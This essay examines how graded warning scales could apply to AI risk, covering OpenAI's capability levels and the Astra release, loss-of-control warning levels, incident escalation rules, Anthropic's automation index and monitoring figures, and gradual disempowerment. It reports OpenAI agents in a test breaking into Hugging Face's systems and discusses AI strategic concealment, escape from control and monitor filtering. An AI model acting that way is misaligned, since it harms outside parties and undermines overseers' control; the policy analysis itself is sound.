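Most of this evidence comes from fast, local dangers that recur. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so residents could learn from repeated experience. A slow-moving risk may produce a single warning that lasts for decades, with no date on which anyone could call it false. Researchers can't calculate a false-alarm ratio for such a risk, and the findings on tornadoes may not apply.

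Australian bushfires are a closer comparison. For *Warning Fatigue*, Mackie (2013) interviewed people in areas where warnings are frequent but a major disaster happens only once every ten or twenty years. According to Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, she found that fatigue made people pay less attention to warnings and changed how they thought about their risk. Fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined. If false alarms were the main cause, it should have grown as more warnings passed without a fire. Mackie instead linked it to the months of media reports about the coming season that people heard before official warnings began. Agencies have little control over this repetition, even if they limit their own warnings.

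There appears to be no controlled study of a public alert level that stays the same for years. The US terror level went unchanged for years, but it was also vague and widely distrusted, so it is poor evidence of what duration alone does. *A Psychosocial Analysis in a Context of Seismic and Volcanic Emergency* (2026) found low trust in institutions, scientists and the media at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples with a long-running series of earthquakes. It suggests that trust may decline when official messages are inconsistent or fail to reduce uncertainty. But it measured trust at only one point in time, so it can't show whether trust had fallen or had always been low.

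A related worry is that the alarm over the 2009 influenza pandemic, which many people considered exaggerated, made them less willing to be vaccinated later. A review, *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation* (2026), offers some support for the general idea. It finds that people with more trust in government and health agencies are consistently more likely to take protective measures, including vaccination. But *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) reports that attempts to make health authorities more trustworthy have little or no effect on behavior, even when they raise trust. People who trust health agencies may also differ from others in ways that make them more willing to get vaccinated.

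Neither review is about 2009. Low uptake after a mild pandemic also wouldn't prove that trust had fallen, since someone who saw neighbors recover within a week could trust the WHO and still decide against a vaccine. A convincing study would have followed the same people's trust and vaccination from before the pandemic to several years after it. It is plausible that the WHO's declaration reduced later vaccination, but without such a study, the size of any effect is unknown.

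### Error, monotony and nothing to do

People may stop paying attention because the alarms are false, because the message never changes, or because they can't do anything about it. Raising the alert threshold helps only with false alarms. False alarms are easier to tolerate when the first measures are cheap and useful anyway. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* (2026) gives the example of checking whether laboratories are prepared, which helps even if no outbreak follows.

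People can stop paying attention to a long-lasting warning even when it is correct. A drought map may accurately show a county in dark red for three years, and residents may stop looking at it. Making the map more accurate wouldn't bring them back, but the agency could limit its announcements to changes in the level or in what people should do.

The most underrated of these causes may be that people have nothing to do when a warning comes. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, the odds of taking protective action were less than half as high for people without a family emergency plan as for people with one. Lacking a plan was associated with as large a drop in those odds as a rise of about 38 percentage points in the false-alarm ratio. This is probably partly because cautious people both make plans and take shelter. But a household with a plan has also decided in advance how to respond to a warning,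 whereas the orange terror alerts rarely made clear what people should do. For a danger that builds over decades, a household may have very little to put in such a plan, so the alert level would need to be tied mainly to the duties of officials and companies.

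## What graded warning scales exist for AI?

The only graded scales for AI that have changed what anyone did are the capability levels that AI developers apply to their own models. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, paused some work on a new model because it might have reached the top level. Research groups have also proposed scales for AI incidents, a business school runs an AI version of the Doomsday Clock, and the developer Anthropic rates how much of its research its own AI does.

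| Scale | What it grades | Levels | Who sets the level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability levels | What a model could do in dangerous fields | High, Critical | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards, limits on access |
| Loss-of-control warning levels | Signs that people are losing control of AI systems | 0 to 5 | No official body | No fixed action |
| Incident escalation rules | An incident, or several with one cause | Discard, alert, escalate | No official body | An international response, if governments adopt the rules |
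| Loss-of-control severity classes | An event already under way | 0 to 2 | No official body | Shutdowns, if governments adopt the classes |
| AI Safety Clock | Experts' opinion of the risk | Minutes to midnight | IMD, a business school | Publicity |
| Automation levels | How much of a task AI does | AL0 to AL5 | Anthropic's models, for Anthropic's own research | Publication |

### Capability levels and the release of Astra

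OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. A level describes what a model could do with the right tools, not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. One is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks for them without human help. The other is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a number, so OpenAI must judge how many systems count as "many".

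On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model in development, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing.

This was a sensible way to use a threshold. OpenAI could not yet be sure about Astra, but a few weeks' delay would do far less harm than a model at the Critical level could. Tedros reasoned similarly in May 2026, when he declared the Ebola emergency before anyone knew the size of the outbreak.

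OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored perfectly on an existing test of writing attacks, but the company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. While taking the new test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also built a complete attack that escaped from a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer. That is good evidence that the model met the first condition, or came very close.

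OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The Critical level required stronger safeguards but did not prevent a release. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake ordinary users' legitimate work for misuse and stop it.

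Some precautions that summer did not result from the level. In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks because of the attack, and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the attack and the possible Critical level as separate developments. The stricter controls on Astra and the limits on access resulted from the level, but the longest pauses probably did not.

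### Developers who grade themselves

OpenAI wrote the criteria, decided that Astra met them, judged its own safeguards and stood to earn money from the release. The people who produce the US Drought Monitor also use judgment, but they don't profit from the ratings they give. To its credit, OpenAI gave its own model the worst available rating, Critical. However, that rating also advertises a powerful product, so giving it wasn't entirely against OpenAI's interest.

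*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also revising the framework in August, while Astra was close to the threshold. The WHO had likewise revised its phases just before using them in 2009, and critics found the timing suspicious. OpenAI had an obvious reason to revise its rules after the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision makes the rules stricter or more convenient for the company. They may also wonder who applies the rules. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments, though OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

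In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. It also said the company was holding back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If that version is at least as capable as its predecessor, both are at the Critical level, and the level can't explain why OpenAI released one and held back the other. The decision depended on how well the company could control each version, which the scale doesn't measure.

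Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own thresholds under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change removed the most demanding trigger in the policy, though it makes commercial sense because a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure.

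Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's assessment, but they can't change the result. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

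By December, OpenAI was proposing capability limits that all developers would share. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit, and the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower perplexity.

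A single number would make the threshold much clearer than "many hardened systems". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves enforcement undecided.

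### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed grading what AI systems have already done, whereas capability levels describe what a model could do. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list possible signs of a threat in advance and then look for documented cases. It names seven signs and describes the following levels, which the institute calls "five warning levels", not counting level 0.

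| Level | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm |
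| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard these levels would be to apply. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it compromised another company's systems, which sounds like the measurable harm of level 4. The list for level 4 doesn't make clear whether one item is enough or all four are necessary. Nor is it clear whether the level applies to a single case or to the whole world, since the criteria include both "three or more signs in one case" and "widespread incidents".

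In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma offers a simpler test for the step from level 3 to level 4, based on whether people can still reverse the situation. This is better than counting signs because it concerns what people can do, but the criterion for level 4 doesn't include this test. She also says several signs may already be converging at level 3, whereas the published list puts the convergence of three or more at level 4.

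The institute says all seven signs have appeared in real use as well as in research, which already rules out levels 0 and 1. By definition, one documented sign is enough to keep the level above 0 permanently, unless the institute stops counting old cases after some time. The American color-coded terror alert never reached its lowest levels either, because officials were afraid to lower it.

The institute wants the levels to help policymakers decide when to intervene, but its executive summary does not assign anyone to set the level or require anyone to act when it changes.

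### Which incidents should trigger an international response?

The escalation rules in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) come closer to a working procedure. The assessor takes an incident through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls for shared information or support, and "discard".

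The first two criteria remove incidents that AI didn't cause or that existing law excludes, such as some military uses. An incident then goes directly to "escalate", whether or not it has done harm, when an AI system assists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when somebody or something copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's systems, or when the developer loses control. For other incidents, the assessor groups those with the same root cause, rates the harm, and asks whether containing it requires more than one country. Harm in the top two severity levels that spreads across borders leads to "escalate". A near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere leads to "alert".

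Gomez and colleagues tried the rules on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". This was useful practice but a weak test of accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules, chose the incidents and had no independent list of right answers. Two of the five "escalate" results also depended on grouping many small harms. When the researchers used numerical descriptions of severity, neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm.

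Their criticism of existing laws is more valuable. One common mistake is to wait for confirmed harm. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers the theft of model weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but a developer may detect a theft and never learn what the thief did. The IHR avoid this mistake by requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

A second mistake is to judge each incident separately, so that even a million minor harms with the same cause never count as a serious incident. European banking rules already require firms to assess related computer failures together.

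Thresholds can also be impossible to apply or much too high. The EU's AI Act counts certain violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer can't identify such a violation from its data. SB 53 sets a clear threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but this would miss a breach that affected 10,000 people. The European banking rules use several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

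The last problem matters most for slow-moving risks. Reporting rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are "standing conditions", which continue at a low level across a large population. The alarm would never stop if the rules counted such a condition as an incident, but nobody would report it if they didn't. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of harm and raising an alarm only when that rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

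That would catch a sudden jump but could miss a slow rise. Suppose a harm affects one user in 1,000, the alarm sounds at 50% above normal, and the rate grows by 10% a year. The alarm never sounds if the regulator compares each year with the one before. If it compares each year with the first, the alarm sounds in the fifth year of growth, when the rate is 61% above the original. The Drought Monitor has the same problem in the drying Southwest, where the record that defines normal includes more and more dry years.

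### Severity classes and gradual disempowerment

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, grades events in which AI systems are already outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. He separates an AI system's deliberate attempts to escape control from accidental losses of control. Accidental losses include gradual disempowerment, the possible slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made people necessary.

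Each group has three severity classes with matching responses. For an accidental loss of control, class 0 calls for measures such as automatic off-switches and human checkpoints, class 1 for emergency shutdowns and the division of national networks, and class 2 for shutdowns across several countries. Gruetzemacher compares these measures to stock exchange circuit breakers, which are prepared in advance, halt trading automatically, and can be reset quickly.

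Circuit breakers can stop a chain reaction between automated systems if somebody breaks the connections in time. They are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, which Gruetzemacher describes as a state in which people have depended on AI for so long that they have lost essential skills or can't collectively decide to switch it off. The framework's main tool is an off-switch, which doesn't help people who can't agree to use it. The framework also leaves detection out of its scope, so it has no threshold for declaring that disempowerment has begun.

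### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight is the point at which artificial general intelligence outside human control could do significant harm. According to IMD (2024), a team of experts sets the time using a dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The school assesses AI's sophistication, autonomy and "execution".

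The dashboard makes the clock look more systematic than the Doomsday Clock, but news feeds measure attention as well as danger, so a famous product launch could fill them without any increase in danger. VOI's *Overcome The Dangers Of Autonomous AI* reports that the clock's director, Michael Wade, also described four phases of risk, from low to critical, and said in 2024 that the world was moving from the medium to the high phase.

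The AI Safety Clock moved nine minutes closer to midnight in its first year. It moved four of those minutes in September 2025, to 20 minutes to midnight, and IMD (2025) attributed that change to a new phase in the development and use of AI. At the first year's pace, the clock would have reached midnight around the end of 2027, but it has since slowed. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page showed 18 minutes in April 2026, and IMD still showed 18 in early September, so the attack on Hugging Face had not moved it. The Doomsday Clock similarly did not move during the Cuban missile crisis.

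No government or company is known to have changed a decision because of the AI Safety Clock. The clock also gives no separate reading for human influence.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's automation index is the only one of these scales that comes close to measuring human influence. It uses levels from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which the research group Epoch AI published in June 2026 and which also lists more than sixty tasks involved in developing AI.

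| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 | Marginal: occasional help that doesn't change how people work |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the directing and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
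| AL5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher in August, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The two models may make the same mistakes about what Claude can do. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The boundary between collaborating and leading depends on how closely a person directed the work, and written records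 may not show this. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would be a simple check.

The increase from under 1% to 26% may also overstate the underlying change. If a quarter of the tasks moved up one level and the rest did not move, the average would rise by only a quarter of a level. The index also doesn't measure speed. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That is compatible with the 26% figure. If the AI-led tasks were 26% of the working time and AI finished them instantly, while everything else took as long as before, the work overall would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74).

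The levels are relevant to human influence because they describe what is left for people to do. At AL4 a person still chooses the goal and can reject the result, and at AL5 that person has almost no role. But the supervisor of one AL4 team might understand the work and often send it back, while the supervisor of another might approve everything because there is no time to read it. A better measure of influence would include how often people reject or change what the AI produces, and whether they could still do the task without it.

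Anthropic published figures on oversight along with the index. An automated monitor checked every action by the AI agents on its main internal platform before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so people could hardly have read them all. But because people review so few records, human control at Anthropic depends heavily on how well the automated monitors choose which ones to pass on.

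These figures cover only Anthropic, where the staff are AI experts and much of the work is code. They don't show whether people are losing influence in a hospital or a ministry, and even Anthropic's customers could use Claude quite differently. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to keep publishing its measurements and to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

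Anthropic's index has no threshold at which the company must act. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed adding consequences to measurements of this kind. Policymakers would identify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new applications for existing AI. Because the rating would then affect the company's business, the company could no longer use its own models to produce the rating.

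## Could a scale show stages of human loss of influence to AI?

Anthropic's automation levels describe how much of a task AI does inside one company. A scale of human influence would have to show whether people, as workers, voters, customers and officials, can still change what their institutions do. No government or research group appears to publish one. Such a scale looks feasible for a single domain, such as courts or public benefits, if a panel sets the level from published indicators and gives its reasons. A single level for the whole world would repeat most of the Doomsday Clock's faults.

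### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people control them directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, police and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also needs officials to enforce its laws, and they can refuse to enforce an outrageous one.

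AI could remove that need without any system rebelling. A company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors follow to stay in business. The state then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages. If AI also does most of the policing and paperwork, the state loses little by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or other resources and often answer less to citizens they hardly tax. The comparison has limits, since Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions.

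Losses of influence in one domain could add to losses in another. Companies that don't need workers can pressure a state that doesn't need workers' taxes, while AI-written media make the arrangement seem normal. People might grow richer even as they lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore separate relative disempowerment, a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need. Prosperity can hide relative disempowerment until absolute disempowerment is hard to prevent.

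### Critics and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, finds the argument convincing only if AI systems are misaligned (they pursue goals their users don't share) or power ends up with a small group of people. It argues that people without wages would still own capital, that income from AI would go to the AI's owners, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves at more than 50%.

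Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would be relying on it more just as it needed them less. He added that owners can keep formal title but lose control. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This is a good objection to the analogy, and it matters for a scale because people would notice a revolution without an indicator.

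Another objection in the critique is that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies probably would not let themselves lose power, because they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to prevent it. Its guess is that, if AI is aligned, a future in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Kulveit answered that heads of large organizations often serve the organization more than they direct it, so AI systems that faithfully served "the government" might leave the president rubber-stamping their decisions.

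The critic's view seems more plausible for the first few decades, but everyone outside the small group would still lose influence. A scale that measured only the influence of humans as a whole would stay at a low alert level while a handful of people took over, so it would have to show which people still had influence.

Another criticism that affects what a scale should count is that handing decisions to AI can be good for people, because human officials are often selfish or incompetent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise states that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. It defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way to restore it.

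Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the second objection, that accounts like Kulveit's contain only feedback that makes things worse and describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organized against technologies, regulated them and fought over them. If he is right, influence could fall in one domain, recover after a backlash and fall again, so a scale would need to move in both directions.

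The critique suggests waiting to respond until problems emerge, because a gradual process leaves time to understand it. Waiting is reasonable only if somebody can see the problems emerging, so even people who reject the larger thesis have a reason to support measurement.

### What researchers propose to measure

No widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, according to *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) from the think tank RAND. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several. Economic ones include AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A cultural one is how much widely read or watched material comes mainly from AI. A political one is how complex legislation becomes, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Kulveit and colleagues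 do not say at what values any of these would become dangerous.

A small public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects indicators of this kind for the economy, culture and society. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post, points out that measures of adoption don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, the programmer may have lost control of the work or may be getting far more done. The post suggests also interviewing users, and treats rubber-stamping as a sign of disempowerment.

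Moon and Boudreaux instead count decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement settles a decision. Suppose five human commissioners decide by majority. Any three of them are enough, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems replace two commissioners, only one of the ten groups is still all human, while six include one AI system and three include both. Replacing 40% of the commissioners therefore cuts the number of all-human groups of three by 90%.

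AI can also gain influence without having a vote. If an AI system picks three options out of fifty and five human commissioners vote on those three, every majority is still human, but the commissioners never see the other 47. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as a separate way to lose agency. In the end state of their model, a single smallest coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of people, so the model also covers the concentration of power that worries Kulveit's critic.

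For work inside organizations, *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes measuring the fraction of actions that AI tools start and how often people override them. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) suggests looking for appeal mechanisms, competent auditors and documented override procedures. This work is still at an early stage, as the global dataset in *The Agentic Economy* doesn't include the capacity to override AI, which is central to the paper's theory.

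Other researchers study individuals. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how far AI assistants support a person's ability to shape their own future, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. These studies could reveal a bad product, but they could miss an institution's loss of power. For example, a court could lose its power to an automated system used earlier in the legal process, even if the people in the court are confident and well supported.

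The most useful proposal is Moon and Boudreaux's "benchmarking reversibility," which means checking whether an organization could return decisions to people. Returning them requires staff who still know the work. Unlike a count of automated decisions, this check distinguishes an agency that delegates by choice from one that no longer has a choice.

### What makes the loss hard to grade

A pandemic phase can change when a laboratory confirms that a virus has spread. Gradual loss of control has no single cause or defining event, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes. It builds up through many decisions to delegate to AI, most of them sensible on their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control may go unnoticed until people have ceded authority.

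Influence also has no unit of measurement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but describes this as conceptual shorthand. The number doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A society in which everyone has half their former influence could get the same score as one in which half the people have none. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no explicit goals, so there is nobody whose control a global scale could measure.

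The benefits of using AI also arrive at the same time as the loss of influence, and often earlier. An automated welfare office might approve a claim in a day instead of eight weeks, and claimants would notice the time saved. The same change may remove the official who could have made an exception for an unusual case, but most claimants will never need an exception. Raising the alert level would therefore mean warning people about a service they like.

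Sectors will also adopt AI at different speeds. A bank may automate fraud checks years before a court automates bail decisions, and a national average would not describe either one accurately. Military commanders might keep full formal authority but have only seconds to consider an AI's recommendation.

Finally, the people and systems that a scale assesses may control its data. Agencies and their suppliers hold the records of what AI decided, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its work those models do. This can bias a scale even if no one cheats. For example, an AI system that sorts a billion records for a human panel influences what the panel sees, and its mistakes may all skew the results in the same direction.

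### Phases, colors, clocks and rules

The WHO's old phases would contribute criteria that outsiders could check. An AI version might reach phase 4 when systems decide most cases in one public service, and phase 6 when they do so in several services in several countries. But it would measure how widely AI was used and not how serious the loss of influence was, just as the WHO's phases measured spread but not severity in 2009. The world could be at phase 6 because AI was renewing driving licenses everywhere, even if people could still correct its decisions. A sequence of phases also suggests that each leads to the next.

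The American color-coded terror alerts gave officials in different agencies a shared vocabulary, and an AI scale could do the same. They are a poor model in other ways, because a tax official who heard that human influence was at "orange" would have nothing specific to do, and no official would want to lower the level. Making alerts expire automatically helped with short-lived threats, but a dependence on AI that took ten years to develop would still be there after the alert expired.

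The Doomsday Clock is better suited to a danger that lasts for decades, and its symbol attracts attention every year. An AI version would have to combine changes in courts, jobs, elections and culture into one setting, with weights that nobody could inspect. It would also have to define midnight. If midnight were the point after which people can't regain influence, experts might recognize it only years later.

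Each COVID-19 rule level lists what people must or must not do, which is an advantage the other models lack. This could work inside one organization. For example, a hospital could publish four levels of automation in advance and state what doctors must check at each. A national version would fail as the English garden rules did, because courts, banks and schools need different rules and the exceptions would multiply. It would also be unclear whether level 3 meant that human influence was in danger or that officials had restricted AI.

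### An ember diagram for delegation

An IPCC-style diagram could have one bar for each domain, with the degree of delegation to AI on the vertical axis instead of temperature. The axis could use the automation levels from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no meaningful human role). The colors would show the risk that people lose the ability to change outcomes. The placements below are invented to show the format.

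| Domain | Moderate risk from | High risk from | Very high risk from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music recommendations | AL4 | AL5 | Not reached |
| Public benefits | AL2 | AL4 | AL5 |
| Criminal sentencing | AL1 | AL3 | AL4 |

This format accommodates the criticism that delegation is sometimes good, because it can show AL4 as nearly harmless in one domain and dangerous in another. It also separates how much delegation there has been from how risky that degree of delegation is. Experts could place the colors using the same structured elicitation as the IPCC's land report.

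The axis is the weak point because experts would have to judge the degree of delegation, whereas scientists measure temperature with instruments. An expert who distrusts AI might rate an office AL4 that a colleague would rate AL3, and also start the red at a lower level, so that distrust would count twice. A domain also has no single level. One country's benefits offices could range from AL1 to AL5, and an average would hide the offices that matter most.

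Delegation is also harder to reverse than the axis suggests. An agency that goes back from AL4 to AL2 after ten years may have nobody left who can do the work, but the bar would show the same color at AL2 as before. Experts could draw two bars for each domain, one assuming the agency keeps trained staff and one assuming it doesn't, much as the IPCC compares levels of adaptation.

Separate bars would also understate the danger if Kulveit and colleagues are right that losses spread between domains. Whoever draws the benefits bar might assume that claimants can go to a human judge. If courts also moved to AL4, that assumption would be false, and the red on the benefits bar should start lower.

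The IPCC's *Climate Change and Land* drew on a large literature. Hardly any studies link a degree of delegation to AI to a measured loss of human influence, so a first diagram would be closer to the IPCC's from 2001, with much of the red placed through discussion. It could still be worth drawing, because experts who had to explain where red begins would learn which studies were missing.

### A panel that adjusts indicators

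A panel could instead follow the Drought Monitor's example and publish a current level for each service, perhaps four times a year. It would start from fixed indicators and adjust the result using reports from people who know the service, such as caseworkers, appeal lawyers and claimants. It would publish the name of whoever drafted the level and the reason for each departure from the indicators.

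Such a panel could catch rubber-stamping. An agency might report that a person reviews every decision, while a caseworker might tell the panel that each review lasts twenty seconds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests to check AI's work may begin to approve them by habit. It also describes workers who are there mainly to take the blame, without real control over the outcome. An agency with either problem would still report that people review 100% of its decisions.

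The panel could not use the Drought Monitor's percentiles because most agencies have no long record of automated decisions. A moving baseline would also make growing dependence look normal, just as dry years change what counts as drought. Fixed thresholds would avoid this, but someone would have to defend them as policy choices.

The Monitor also gets much of its data from instruments that ranchers don't own. A panel on AI would depend on the agencies it was grading to share data, unless a law gave it access to their records. Like ranchers who want payments, caseworkers whose jobs are at risk have a reason to exaggerate the problem.

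The two models work best together. An ember diagram, redrawn every few years, could show how much delegation is risky in each domain, and a panel could report where particular services fall on that scale.

### An invented example: a benefits agency

A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a month, with an AI system doing much of the work. All numbers in this example, including the thresholds, are invented. The panel uses three indicators and four levels, with level 4 the most serious.

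| Indicator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | The agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims decided without human review | Under 25% | 25% to under 50% | 50% to under 75% | 75% or more | 68%, level 3 |
| Share of appeals that overturn the system | Under 5% | 5% to under 10% | 10% to under 20% | 20% or more | 4%, level 1 |
| Time needed to restore manual operation | Under 2 weeks | 2 to under 9 weeks | 9 to 26 weeks | Over 26 weeks | 6 weeks, level 2 |

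The average of 3, 1 and 2 is 2. A rule that takes the worst indicator gives 3.

At level 2 the agency must publish its figures every quarter and rehearse manual processing once a year. At level 3 a person must also review every refusal, and the agency may not extend the system to other benefits. Suppose the system refuses 20% of the 68,000 claims it decides alone each month, or 13,600 claims. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 6,800 hours a month, which is work for about 49 full-time caseworkers who each have 140 hours a month for reviews. Whether the agency has to hire them depends on which of the two ways of combining the three numbers is used.

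The finance ministry, the agency's director and the company that supplies the system would object to level 3. They would point out that only 4% of appeals succeed and that extra reviews would delay payments. Claimants' groups and the staff union would object to level 2, because the average lets a good appeals figure offset the two-thirds of decisions that nobody looks at.

The appeals figure deserves less weight than the average gives it. If 5% of refused claimants appeal, there are 680 appeals, and about 27 succeed. The other 12,920 refusals go unchecked. Suppose an auditor takes a random sample of 1,000 refusals and finds that 130 were wrong. That suggests about 1,770 wrongful refusals a month, while appeals correct only about 27. If the panel applied the same cut-offs to the audit's 13%, this indicator would be at level 3 and the average would also round to 3.

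It is debatable even whether a higher value of this indicator is better or worse. A high rate of successful appeals may mean that the system is bad, but it also means that people can still overrule it. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate, that claimants can't afford to appeal, or that the tribunal defers to the machine.

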